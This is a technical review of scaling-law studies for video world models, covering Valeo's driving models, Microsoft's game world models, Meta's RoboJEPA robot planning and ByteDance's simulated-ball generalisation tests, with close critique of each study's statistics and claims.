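The 9-billion-parameter model made about two passes through its training clips. To test whether it needed more footage, the Valeo team trained the 135-million-parameter model on a fixed number of clips, counting repeats, drawn from smaller and smaller pools. After 12.5 million clips, the loss was 0.0939 with the full 5,500 hours of footage and 0.0980 with 55 hours, although the model saw each clip in the smaller pool close to 200 times. The loss rose sharply only with 5.5 hours, when the model saw each clip close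 to 2,000 times.

The team calls repetition below about 200 passes harmless, which is a little too strong. The loss rose by 0.0041, about as much as their size law predicts from making the model 40 per cent smaller. Some of that rise could be noise, because the full-footage run in this test finished about 0.002 below the curve the team had fitted to the same model size. Either way, the rise is small given that 99 per cent of the footage was discarded.

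Next-token language models gain less from repeated data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that a few passes over the same text work almost as well as new text, but that the returns fall very quickly after about 16 passes. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 next-token models with 100 text diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words. Repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about 100 passes in the diffusion models, compared with about four in the next-token models. The diffusion models also showed no overfitting, meaning that their validation loss never started to rise.

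Validation loss does eventually rise when a model keeps training on the same data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a rule to more than 21,000 training runs. Under this rule, the number of passes a text diffusion model can make before its validation loss rises grows with the amount of distinct text to the power 0.39 and shrinks with model size to the power 0.55. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models of small face images. Overfitting began after a number of training steps proportional to the number of images, and wider networks reached that point sooner, roughly in proportion to the square root of their parameter count. Larger collections delayed overfitting even when every update used the whole collection, so that models at the same step had seen each image equally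 often. This suggests that the balance between model size and distinct data matters more than the number of repeats alone.

If either rule also holds for driving video, a 9-billion-parameter model would start to overfit after about a tenth as many passes as the 135-million-parameter model in Valeo's test. That is still well above two passes, so repetition probably did not cause the large model's shortfall.

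It is less clear why diffusion models tolerate repetition. The Valeo team suggests the reason is that flow matching draws new noise and a new noise level each time a clip is repeated, so the model never trains on quite the same problem twice. A next-token model predicts the same tokens from the same context on every pass. The team did not test this explanation, for example by reusing the same noise for each clip.

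Part of the idea has failed a test on images. In flow matching, both the input and the target are partly random. The target is random because several training images could have produced the same noisy input, and the target points to only one of them. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, replaced this random target with the exact average over the possible images. On two collections of small images, the resulting models generalised about as well as those trained with random targets, and sometimes better. So random targets are not the main reason that these models generalise. Random inputs might still be, since both training methods kept them.

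Some evidence from text supports that possibility. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. A plain next-token model averaged 46.8 per cent on six language tests. Hiding random parts of its input raised this to 48.0, almost level with the 48.1 of a full diffusion model. Using ordinary dropout, which switches off random units in the network during training, raised it to 51.3. Prabhudesai and colleagues had also tried hiding input tokens but saw no benefit. They attributed the diffusion model's advantage to the many different orders in which it learns to predict words. The two results conflict, but if Gao and colleagues are right, a next-token video model with suitable dropout might learn as much from repeated footage as a diffusion model does.

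The closest comparison on general video is less encouraging. *VidaForge* (2026) describes training a 1.3-billion-parameter video diffusion model from scratch, with either one pass over about 580,000 clips or two passes over half as many. On VBench, a set of automatic quality tests, the full pool scored 60.6, a random half scored 59.5, and a half chosen for quality scored 59.7. Even a single repeat, in place of new clips, seems to have lowered the score by about a point. But the models were at an early stage and did not consistently produce coherent video, and the difference is not much larger than the spread between repeated runs.

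The validation losses in that experiment are more troubling for anyone who relies on scaling laws, because the half chosen for quality gave the lowest loss, even on clips the quality filter had rejected, yet the full pool gave the best videos. The Valeo team judged their smaller pools by validation loss alone, so they could have missed a similar drop in video quality, or a tendency to copy particular clips.

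### Lower loss and better video

The Valeo team did measure quality for the main series of models. Each model generated 2.5-second videos from a single real frame, for 2,000 test clips balanced across 11 kinds of manoeuvre. The team then computed FID and FVD scores. FID uses a separate network to extract features from real and generated frames and compares their statistics, and FVD does the same for whole clips. The team computed each score with two different networks. Lower scores are better.

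Every score improved greatly between the 20-million-parameter model and the 1.1-billion-parameter one. The last step, to 9 billion, was less uniform:

| Score and feature network | 1.1 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, Inception | 5.61 | 4.91 | −12% |
| FID, DINOv2 | 87.05 | 60.81 | −30% |
| FVD, I3D | 33.94 | 37.16 | +9% |
| FVD, VideoMAE | 89.49 | 75.86 | −15% |

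Both frame scores improved with the larger model, but one video score improved and the other got worse. The team writes that the strongest gains were on the video measures, but in these numbers the largest gain is in a frame score. After further training to follow a given vehicle path, the larger model was ahead on all four scores. The team then fine-tuned these path-following versions on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, where both did far better than earlier open models. On nuScenes, FVD with I3D improved with size, but FVD with VideoMAE got slightly worse. The team attributes the worse score to a lower learning rate for the large model.

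Individual frames improved with size in every comparison, but motion improved less reliably. Control over the car's path barely changed. In the versions trained to follow a path, the average distance between the real path and the one in the generated video was 3.92 metres for the smaller model and 3.84 metres for the larger. The tool that extracts these paths from video has an average error of 0.90 metres on nuScenes.

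The large model looks better in one difficult scene that the team shows in detail. They asked for five seconds of video, twice the length of a training clip. Models with fewer than 20 million parameters quickly lost track of objects, and the 1.1-billion-parameter model broke down after about 2.5 seconds. Only the 9-billion-parameter models kept the scene and its motion consistent to the end. This is a single example, but it suggests that extra size can improve long videos in ways that scores on short clips don't measure.

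None of these tests measures whether the model can handle unfamiliar conditions. The team assigned whole trips to either training or testing, so no drive appears in both, but they deliberately kept the mix of countries the same, which makes the test trips in-distribution. The nuScenes results don't measure it either, because the models trained on nuScenes first. Wayve used a stricter test in *GAIA-1*, measuring its scaling curve on roads excluded from the training data, though in the same city. It also showed videos in which the model, told to steer out of its lane, produced a plausible view of the result. Wayve says the training data, recorded by expert drivers, contained no such behaviour. These were selected examples, so they show that the model can sometimes go beyond its data but not how often.

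For a driving system, the more useful test is whether a better video model leads to better driving. Bartoccioni and colleagues added a module that plans the car's path from the video model's internal features. Increasing the video model's size from 185 million to 1.2 billion parameters improved the predicted images, lowering FID on the fourth generated nuScenes frame from 39.8 to 26.1. Larger models also planned paths closer to those of human drivers on recorded trips. But in a simulator, where each decision changes the next camera image, neither larger models nor more data made the driving consistently safer.

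## World models of games and robots: from prediction error to successful action

Researchers can use games and robots to study more closely the gap between better prediction and better action seen in Valeo's driving simulator. In both fields, they train world models that take actions as input and predict how a scene will change if a player presses a button or a robot arm moves left. They can compare the predictions with recordings, and they can also have a robot search the predictions to choose its movements.

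### Eight years of one video game

Pearce and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained world models on *Bleeding Edge*, a fast game in which two teams of four fight across several maps. The game's developer supplied recordings of about 61,000 matches, with every player's controller inputs. The recordings total 8.6 years of play when each player is counted separately, or 1.63 billion frames at ten frames per second.

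A frozen encoder turned each frame into either 256 or 540 tokens from a codebook of 4,096 entries, and another 16 tokens represented the player's button and joystick inputs. The model received ten frames, each followed by its action tokens, and learned to predict the tokens of the next frame one at a time. Because the actions are part of the sequence, the model can learn how each one affects the frames after it. After training, a researcher can supply new actions and generate the frames that follow.

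To find the best model size for each compute budget, Pearce and colleagues trained models of up to 206 million parameters, each for long enough that a larger model would have made better use of the compute. They then fitted a power law to the sizes with the lowest loss at each budget. With an encoder that produced 256 tokens per frame, the best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, almost exactly the equal split between model size and data that Chinchilla found for text. With 540 tokens per frame, the exponent was 0.62. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model would therefore be about 30 times larger with the 256-token encoder and about 70 times larger with the 540-token one. Henighan and colleagues had reported an exponent of about 0.7 regardless of the encoder.

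Other differences confound the comparison between the two encoders. The 540-token encoder was five times larger, had a different design and processed frames of 180 by 300 pixels instead of 128 by 128. The world models that used it trained on seven maps, while the 256-token models trained on one. Its frames are so much larger that each token covers 100 pixels instead of 64, although Pearce and colleagues call it less compressed because it uses more tokens per frame. The exponent also depends on the fitting method. When they fitted a formula to the full training curves instead of the best-performing models, the exponent for 540 tokens rose from 0.62 to 0.78, a larger change than the difference between the encoders.

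A smaller experiment better isolates the encoder's effect. Using 14 days of recordings from a robot arm, the Microsoft team trained five encoders that turned each image into 16, 36, 64, 100 or 256 tokens. They then trained world models of five sizes on each encoder's output and repeated the process three times. The exponent for model size rose with the number of tokens per image. All these models had fewer than a million parameters, so the trend may not hold for large ones. The same pattern appears in text, where models trained on books one character at a time had an exponent of 0.66, compared with 0.44 for models trained on the same collection with GPT-2's tokeniser, which often packs several characters into one token.

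The cause of this pattern is less clear. In a less compressed code, each token is easier to predict, so a model should need fewer parameters and fewer examples. Pearce and colleagues say they cannot tell in advance which of the two falls faster, and the exponent depends on their relative rates.

The exponent also depends on what the model has to predict. When Pearce and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same 540-token recordings to predict the player's actions instead of the next frame, the exponent fell to 0.32. At 10^19 FLOPs, the best model had 11 million parameters instead of 110 million. Only 16 of every 556 tokens counted towards the loss, and each carried less information about the scene, since a player may push the stick forward to chase an enemy, to escape from one or to reach a checkpoint. The researchers tested this explanation with small models on the works of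 Shakespeare. When they scored the models on only the last of every 16 characters, and had them predict only which of two groups that character belonged to, the exponent dropped from 0.63 to 0.15.

Exponents ranged from 0.32 to 0.78 on recordings of a single game, so a universal value for video is hard to defend. Differences between encoders may also partly explain why Kuaishou, Tencent and Adobe disagreed about how fast to enlarge their models. But this is uncertain because those were diffusion models, and Pearce and colleagues tested next-token models.

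### Does a lower loss mean better predictions of play?

Within one encoder and one task, the law extrapolated well to a larger model. Pearce and colleagues trained a 256-token model with 894 million parameters, more than four times the size of any model used to fit the law, using ten times as much compute. If the law is right, a model's loss should come closest to the predicted best loss at the compute budget for which its size is optimal. This model's loss came closest at about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, where its size and number of training tokens were both close to the predicted optimum.

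This check on model size is more direct than Yin and colleagues', but it is still imprecise because the loss changes little near the optimum. The loss also differed slightly from the forecast, and Pearce and colleagues suspect the batch size and learning rate, which they had not tuned extensively for this model.

They then tested whether checkpoints with lower loss generated better video. Each checkpoint generated ten seconds of play from one real frame and a real sequence of actions, with only the most recent second as context. They compared 1,024 of these videos with the recordings. Loss had a correlation of 0.83 with FVD and 0.77 with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look.

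These correlations leave 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the scores unexplained. They also include checkpoints from early in training, which makes a high correlation easier to get, because a model that cannot yet draw the map does badly on every measure. Choosing between two well-trained models is harder. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) tested models that predict the results of a series of actions. After training on 1.5 million videos, a next-token model with 1 billion parameters had a lower validation error than one with 70 million, but it did worse on all three measures of reasoning.

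Pearce and colleagues found a closer link between loss and success in models that imitate players. In their reanalysis of published results from Atari games and NetHack, the correlation between loss and game score was stronger than −0.94 in every game. Those games are simple, and the models were copying a highly skilled player, so a better copy was bound to play better. Because a world model does not imitate a player, its predictions help only if something else can use them to choose good actions.

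### Other measurements of next-token video

Comparing how fast the loss falls across studies is as difficult as comparing the best model sizes. Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, trained a family of next-token models called Toto on web video, film from head-mounted cameras and still images. From six model sizes they fitted

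L(C) = 7.32 · C^(−0.0378)

and set it beside GPT-3's law for text, which has an exponent of 0.048. Ten times more compute cuts the loss by 8.3 per cent under the video law and by 10.5 per cent under the text law. Rajasegaran and colleagues warn that the two are not directly comparable, but still conclude that video models improve more slowly.

Neither formula has a floor, which makes both exponents look small, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. The Toto result therefore does not mean that video models improve four times more slowly than Henighan and colleagues found. The ratio of the video exponent to the text exponent is more informative. It is 0.79 for the two laws without a floor and 0.78 (0.14 to 0.18) for the laws with a floor. The close agreement may be luck, but both ratios suggest that video models improve somewhat more slowly than text models.

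Rajasegaran and colleagues suggest that the reason is repetition between neighbouring frames, and expect encoders with more compressed, more meaningful tokens to help.

*VideoFlexTok* (2026), from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, describes an encoder of that kind. It orders the tokens for each moment of video from coarse to fine. The first few capture the objects and their motion, and later ones add detail, so the main model can stop early and the decoder can fill in the rest. A 1.1-billion-parameter text-to-video model using this encoder produced results comparable to those of a 5.2-billion-parameter model with a conventional grid of tokens.

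*VideoFlexTok* sets the amount of training data using the text rule of 20 tokens per parameter. This is risky because the number of tokens in a clip depends on the encoder. A ten-second clip takes 5,376 tokens on a conventional grid but only 672 in the paper's short format. Under the text rule, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, which is 3.7 million clips on the grid and 30 million in the short format. The rule can be right for both only if the best amount of video also changes eightfold with the encoder. The paper did not apply the rule in one set of experiments, which shortened the sequences but kept the number of training steps the same, so those models were trained on far fewer tokens.

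### A robot model that predicts features

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) presents a family of world models from Meta that predict image features instead of pixels or tokens. A frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, divides each camera image into patches, 300 of them at the lower of two resolutions, and describes each patch with 1,664 numbers, called features. The world model takes the features of recent frames, along with the robot's position and next action, and predicts the features of the next frame in a single pass.

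The loss is the average absolute difference between the predicted and real features. When several outcomes are possible, the best single guess under this loss is the median, so the lowest achievable loss depends on how unpredictable the features are once the action is known. Because the model predicts features, it does not have to reproduce every pixel.

Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public datasets totalling 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids. Several cameras often filmed the same movement, so the video covers only 6,692 hours of distinct robot activity. The team trained models of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using up to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOPs.

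Zholus and colleagues measured quality by the error on a rollout, a longer prediction in which each output becomes part of the next input. Starting from one real observation, the model predicted nine steps ahead, given a recorded sequence of actions. Half of the evaluation used DROID, a collection of recordings of a robot arm in real rooms, and half used the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa. They call these tests out-of-distribution because the scenes were new. But both collections also supplied training data, so the robots and kinds of movement were familiar, and the tests provide little evidence about extrapolation.

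### A scaling law that bends

An ordinary power law did not predict the larger models well enough, so Zholus and colleagues added a term:

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E

E is the irreducible error. If γ is zero, this is the usual power law plus a constant. Otherwise, the reducible error follows a curve on logarithmic axes, with slope α − 2γ ln C. In the DROID fit, α is 1.91 and γ is 0.02308, so the slope is about −0.22 at 10^20 FLOPs and −0.43 at 10^22, and it steepens by another 0.11 with each further tenfold increase in compute.

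The curved law's rising exponent does not necessarily mean larger gains from added compute, because the new term also raises the estimated floor. At 10^22 FLOPs, both the ordinary and curved laws give an error of about 0.234 on DROID. The ordinary law puts the floor at 0.182, leaving 0.052 to remove, and halving that takes about 100 times the compute. The curved law puts the floor at 0.218, leaving 0.016, and halving that takes between four and five times the compute. The curved law therefore predicts that the error will quickly approach a limit that is already close. Going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOPs would lower the error by 0.011 under the ordinary law and by 0.004 under the curved one.

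Zholus and colleagues fitted four candidate formulas to the models with up to 2 billion parameters, then tested how well each predicted the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion. The formulas were the ordinary and curved laws, the broken power law of Caballero and colleagues with one break, and a newer "unified" law that treats model size and data separately.

| Formula | Floor on DROID | Floor on RoboCasa | Average forecast miss, DROID | Average forecast miss, RoboCasa |
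|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power law | 0.182 | 0.075 | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Curved power law | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken power law | about 0.2 | about 0.17 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law | 0.098 | 0.046 | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The curved law did best on both collections. The ordinary law did worst on DROID, where its exponent was 0.151. That is very close to the values found for web video and driving, so a similar exponent does not guarantee a good forecast.

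Zholus and colleagues chose the curved law because it best predicted the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so an independent test of it would need a still larger model. The extrapolation was also short, reaching less than four times beyond the fitted range unless the 8-billion-parameter model trained for more steps than the 2-billion-parameter model. Each training step takes 3.8 times as much compute for the larger model. The formula can describe only a limited range of compute, because with the DROID constants it predicts that error rises with compute below about 10^18 FLOPs.

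The floors matter more for anyone planning a bigger model. On DROID, all four formulas predicted the larger models' error to within 0.002 on average, less than 1 per cent of the total, but their floors range from 0.098 to 0.218. The curved law predicts an error of 0.223 at 10^23 FLOPs, which leaves room for a further improvement of between 0.005 and 0.125, depending on which floor is right.

Zholus and colleagues take the higher floors as a sign that their models are close to exhausting the data, and they recommend collecting more varied recordings rather than just adding parameters. That is plausible, because they say they trained for several passes over a fixed collection. But when they adapted the unified law, they left out its overfitting term because, they said, each run made only one pass. If the runs did repeat the data, the unified law was not tested fairly, and repetition may be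 part of why the curve bends.

### From prediction error to planning

To perform a task, the robot needs an image of the finished result, which the encoder converts into goal features. A planning program then draws random action sequences, uses the world model to predict the result of each, and measures how far the final predicted features are from the goal features. It keeps the best sequences and draws new ones close to them for the next round. On the real arm, it compared 4,096 five-step sequences in each of 10 to 15 rounds. The arm carried out the first two actions of the best sequence, the cameras took new images, and the search began again.

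The planner minimises the same distance between features that the model learned to minimise in training, so prediction error is more likely to track success here than in most video generators. Planning is still a harder test than validation. Validation rollouts follow actions that someone carried out, while the planner tries thousands of others and chooses the one with the best predicted result, and that prediction may be wrong.

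In RoboCasa, the Meta team set four tasks in kitchens that they had kept out of training. Each began to work at a different level of training compute:

| Task | Training compute at which it began to work |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target position | about 10^20 FLOPs |
| Move a held object to a target position | about 3 × 10^20 |
| Reach a target behind an obstacle | about 10^21 |
| Push an object towards a target | about 10^22 |

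In the two easier tasks, the planner could succeed by getting closer to the goal at every step, and results improved steadily with compute. In the obstacle task, the arm had to go around a kitchen appliance, which required planning several steps ahead. The original models' results on this task rose only weakly with compute, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with 1 billion, even though the models' prediction error had fallen smoothly.

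Zholus and colleagues suspected that training on rollouts of only two steps had given the models few chances to learn to correct their own errors over a longer plan. They repeated just the last phase of training, with ten-step rollouts and some images at higher resolution. Each training step in this phase took roughly three to four times as much compute. When total compute exceeded about 10^21 FLOPs, the change reduced prediction error even after counting the extra compute. It also lowered the fitted floor on that error without any new data. Results on the obstacle task now improved clearly with compute, though models below 300 million parameters still got the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. Because the team changed the rollout length and the resolution together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

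So prediction error was a good guide to success on the obstacle task only after training had prepared the models for long plans. This may also be relevant to Valeo's result, since a model that learns from recorded drives gets little training on the situations its own mistakes create.

The pushing task needed the most compute. The robot's arm starts and finishes in the same position, so the first image and the goal differ only in where the object is. To succeed, the model has to predict that contact with the gripper will move the object. No model succeeded below about 10^22 FLOPs, and only the models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained with that much compute. The success criterion was lenient, since a push counted if the object moved towards its target at all.

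The error curve shows no sign of this threshold. In the fit for the original models, the error on RoboCasa falls by only about a tenth between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs. The pushing results come from the retrained models, whose errors are lower, but their curve is smooth too. The object covers only a small part of the image, so its motion barely affects the average error. Finding out when a robot will be able to push a cup would therefore require testing for it directly. Zholus and colleagues similarly recommend building tests of the desired abilities first, then estimating how much compute those abilities need.

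Their curves for planning success are smooth partly because of how they selected the data. To trace the best result at each level of compute, they dropped models that fell too far below the running average. The cut-off was strict for the two easy tasks and looser for the obstacle task, and they kept every point for pushing. The curves therefore show what a good training run can achieve, and a single new run could do noticeably worse.

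### Results on a real arm

Zholus and colleagues also tested the models on a real robot arm, which had to grasp an object, lift it and hold it up, or pick it up and place it at a target. They gave each model one image of the goal and no extra training for the task. These are the success rates, with a simple average of the three tasks in the last column:

| Parameters | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place | Average |
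|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% | 16% |
| 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% | 17% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% | 38% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% | 37% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% | 48% |

The average tripled as the models grew nearly 400 times larger. Lifting improved most. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

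The trend across all eight model sizes is convincing, but the differences between neighbouring sizes are not. The paper reports 30 attempts per model and task, but a success rate of 2 per cent is impossible with 30 attempts, and the lifting figures look like counts out of 50. Assuming 30 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the largest model's grasping rate runs from about 49 to 81 per cent. Success at pick and place rose from 17 per cent with the smallest model to 27 per cent with the largest, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the 2-billion-parameter model did best on that task.

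For comparison, the team ran π0.5, a model that controls a robot directly from written instructions. It succeeded in 53 per cent of pick-and-place attempts, about twice the rate of the largest RoboJEPA model, but in only 5 per cent of grasps and none of the lifts. The comparison is rough because the two systems were trained differently and received their goals in different forms. Still, it suggests that better prediction alone had not made the RoboJEPA models strong at the hardest of the three tasks.

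Zholus and colleagues call prediction error a reliable proxy for tests on real robots. Their evidence is better in simulation, where they could test many checkpoints of every size. On the real arm they tested only one checkpoint per size, the one with the most training compute. Model size, compute and prediction error therefore all changed together, and success would have correlated with any of them. A stricter test would compare models of the same size with different prediction errors, or check whether a small model with a low error succeeds more often than a large one with a high error.

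### The encoder that would not scale

The RoboJEPA project first used an older encoder, V-JEPA 2, and its results did not scale predictably. World models above a certain size often collapsed during training, and adding data sometimes made training unstable or caused it to diverge. Scaling became regular after Zholus and colleagues switched to V-JEPA 2.1. All their scaling laws therefore describe world models that share this encoder, whose size stayed fixed as the world models grew.

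To explain the difference, Zholus and colleagues compared published test results for the two encoders. Both recognise objects and actions about equally well, but V-JEPA 2.1 is much better at tasks that depend on detail in each part of the image. It scores 47.9 for labelling the regions of a picture, against 24.4 for V-JEPA 2, and its error in estimating depth is less than half as large. The researchers suggest that this local detail matters most for scaling a robot's world model, but this is only a hypothesis because the encoders also differ in size and training.

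The order is reversed on IntPhys2, which tests whether a system can recognise physically impossible events. V-JEPA 2 scores 66.0 per cent and V-JEPA 2.1 scores 58.8 per cent. The features of V-JEPA 2.1, the encoder that made scaling predictable, thus carried less usable information about whether an event was physically possible.

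## ByteDance's simulated balls: scale helps inside the training range and fails outside it

Kang, Yue and colleagues, from ByteDance and two universities, wanted to test OpenAI's claim about Sora and world simulation. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (November 2024), they built video models using only simulated clips of simple moving objects. They knew exactly which speeds and sizes each model was trained on, whereas in the driving, game and robot studies nobody knew exactly which situations the training clips contained.

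### Three motions and one measure of error

Each clip shows one or two coloured balls on a plain background for 3.2 seconds, in 32 frames of 128 by 128 pixels. The Box2D physics engine simulates the balls in a square world ten units wide. In uniform motion, one ball travels horizontally at a constant speed. In the collision clips, two balls of different sizes and speeds meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy. In the parabola clips, a ball starts with a horizontal speed and falls under gravity. All the balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the rest.

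The training clips used speeds of 1 to 4 units per second and radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units. For the out-of-distribution tests, Kang and colleagues used speeds of up to 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, or values outside the training range for both.

The researchers trained diffusion transformers with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters from scratch, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. They also trained a 456-million-parameter model on the largest uniform-motion dataset. A pretrained, frozen encoder compressed the clips. Every run consisted of 100,000 updates with 256 clips each, or 25.6 million clips including repeats, so a larger dataset added variety but not more training. The models saw each clip about 850 times with the smallest dataset and eight or nine times with the largest.

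To score a generated clip, the researchers located the centre of each ball from its coloured pixels, worked out its velocity from one frame to the next, and compared that with the simulator:

e = (1 / (N·|T|)) · Σ_i Σ_t |v_(i,t) − v̂_(i,t)|

Here v is the ball's velocity in the generated clip, v̂ is its true velocity, N is the number of balls, and |T| is the number of frames in which the balls are fully in view. For collisions, only frames after the impact count. Locating a ball from pixels is slightly imprecise, so even the simulator's own clips have errors of 0.010 in uniform motion, 0.012 in collisions and 0.021 in parabolas, and no model can be expected to do better. Running these clips through the encoder and decoder raises the errors by at most 0.0014, so the encoder preserves nearly all the information about speed.

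### Errors inside and outside the training range

Inside the training range, error fell with scale for uniform motion, collisions and parabolas. In uniform motion, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model trained on the most, which removed about four-fifths of the avoidable error.

Outside the range, the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips had an error of 0.427, about 35 times its error inside. Kang and colleagues show most of these results as graphs, but Tang, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models*, list the numbers. These are the out-of-distribution errors for uniform motion:

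| Parameters | 30,000 clips | 300,000 clips | 3 million clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 million | 0.435 | 0.293 | 0.288 |
| 89.5 million | 0.433 | 0.328 | 0.358 |
| 310 million | 0.378 | 0.385 | 0.427 |

The middle entry comes from Kang and colleagues, because Tang and colleagues repeat the 30,000-clip figure there, probably by mistake.

Outside the training range, error shows no consistent trend. With more data, the smallest model's error fell by a third and the largest model's rose by an eighth. With 3 million clips, larger models did worse, and the 456-million-parameter model brought no improvement. In collisions, more data cut the error of the 310-million-parameter model from 0.270 to 0.161, but this was still ten times its error inside the range. Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling has little effect outside the training range, or even a negative one.

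However, they give only one figure for each combination of model and dataset, and do not report how much results vary between repeated runs. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on images. They trained a model ten times to draw an arrow at a requested angle, changing only the random seed. On angles outside the training range, four runs had an average error below 2 degrees and three had an average error above 30 degrees. If the ball experiments are similarly noisy, a moderate trend in either direction could go unnoticed.

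The datasets also differ less than their sizes suggest. Uniform-motion clips vary only in starting position, speed and radius. If the clips form an even grid of speeds and radii, 30,000 of them cover about 170 of each, with neighbouring speeds less than 0.02 apart. Three million cover about 1,700 of each. The extra clips fill in a range that was already densely covered, and none shows a ball faster than 4. This result is good evidence that finer coverage of a narrow range doesn't teach a model what happens beyond it, but weaker evidence about web video, where a larger collection usually adds new kinds of scene.

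The size of the errors suggests that the models pulled unfamiliar speeds only part of the way back towards the training range. A model that always replaced an unfamiliar speed with the nearest one in its training data would be wrong by 0.6 on average for the slow balls and by 1.25 for the fast ones, if the test speeds are evenly spread. It would make no error on the tests where only the radius is unfamiliar, so its average error would be roughly 0.6 to 0.7 if the three kinds of test count equally. Kang and colleagues did not report this baseline, but their models' errors were lower, between 0.29 and 0.43.

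Sethi and colleagues did include such a baseline in their image tests, which also asked for circles of a given size. After training on radii of 5 to 20 pixels, their models drew circles accurately up to about 4 pixels above that range and 2 pixels below it. Beyond that, the circles failed the accuracy test but were still closer to the requested radius than the nearest training radius was, except when the requested radius was 1 pixel. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to extrapolation.

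### New combinations of familiar objects

Scale helped much more when the objects were familiar and only their combination was new. Kang and colleagues tested this with PHYRE, a two-dimensional simulator in which objects fall, roll and collide. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as bars, jars and standing sticks. The researchers called each of the 70 possible combinations a template. They kept ten templates for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips per template. The sizes and positions of the objects varied from clip to clip.

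The models saw only the first frame, in which nothing has yet moved. Ten people then watched the generated videos and judged, on first impression, whether each one obeyed physical laws. The "abnormal" rate is the share that they judged did not:

| Parameters | Training templates | Training clips | Abnormal, familiar templates | Abnormal, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
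| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The two models trained on 60 templates did about equally well on familiar templates, but the smaller one failed more than twice as often on new ones. A test on familiar templates alone would not have shown that model size mattered for new combinations.

Kang and colleagues call the trend in templates a scaling law, and advise developers to increase the diversity of combinations rather than just the volume of data. But the number of clips rose along with the number of templates. Separating their effects would have required training on 6 templates with 6 million clips, or on 60 templates with 0.6 million, and neither the paper nor its appendix includes such a run. Adding clips of the same 6 templates would probably have helped little, since the six-template model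 already handled those templates well.

Sethi and colleagues made the missing comparison with images, varying the number of distinct combinations, such as particular colours with particular shapes, separately from the number of images of each. Models trained on many combinations with few images of each did better on new combinations than models trained on few combinations with many images of each. So Kang and colleagues are probably right about diversity, although their experiment doesn't establish it.

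The evidence for a scaling law is weak. A power law with an exponent of about 0.83 passes almost exactly through the three abnormal rates, but three points are barely enough to test a formula with two constants. Each rate for new templates comes from only 100 videos. If those videos are independent, the 95 per cent intervals run from about 12 to 27 per cent for 30 templates and from 6 to 17 per cent for 60. The experiment also can't extend the line much further, because only 70 templates exist.

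Success on new templates doesn't rule out imitation either. For any set of four objects, 16 other sets differ from it by just one object. The 60-template training set included at least seven of those 16 for every test scene, and about 14 on average. The six-template training set included one or two. Adding templates therefore made the closest training scene more similar to the test scene, so a model that adapted similar cases would also have improved.

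The six-template model still failed often, even though its templates had been chosen to include every possible pair of the eight object types. Training on every pair was not enough for the model to predict what four objects would do. Even the best model produced some bad videos, in which balls disappeared, rigid bars broke and rejoined, and a jar hung in mid-air.

Smaller experiments showed which movements a model could combine after seeing them in separate clips. In one, half the training clips showed a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, and the other half showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. The model could then generate both movements at once. Another model learned from clips of two balls colliding and separate clips of a red ball bouncing off a wall. It correctly showed a collision followed by the blue ball bouncing. But when the bouncing clips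 used for training contained no red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after the collision. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had retrieved a bouncing clip without a red ball.

### What the models do with an unfamiliar ball

To study such behaviour more closely, Kang and colleagues went back to single balls and removed part of the training range. One model trained only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When given opening frames of a ball moving at a speed between these bands, it tended to generate a ball that sped up or slowed down towards one of them. With a narrower gap, the models reproduced most speeds correctly. Adding back a small part of the missing range also helped, even though the number of training clips stayed at 200,000.

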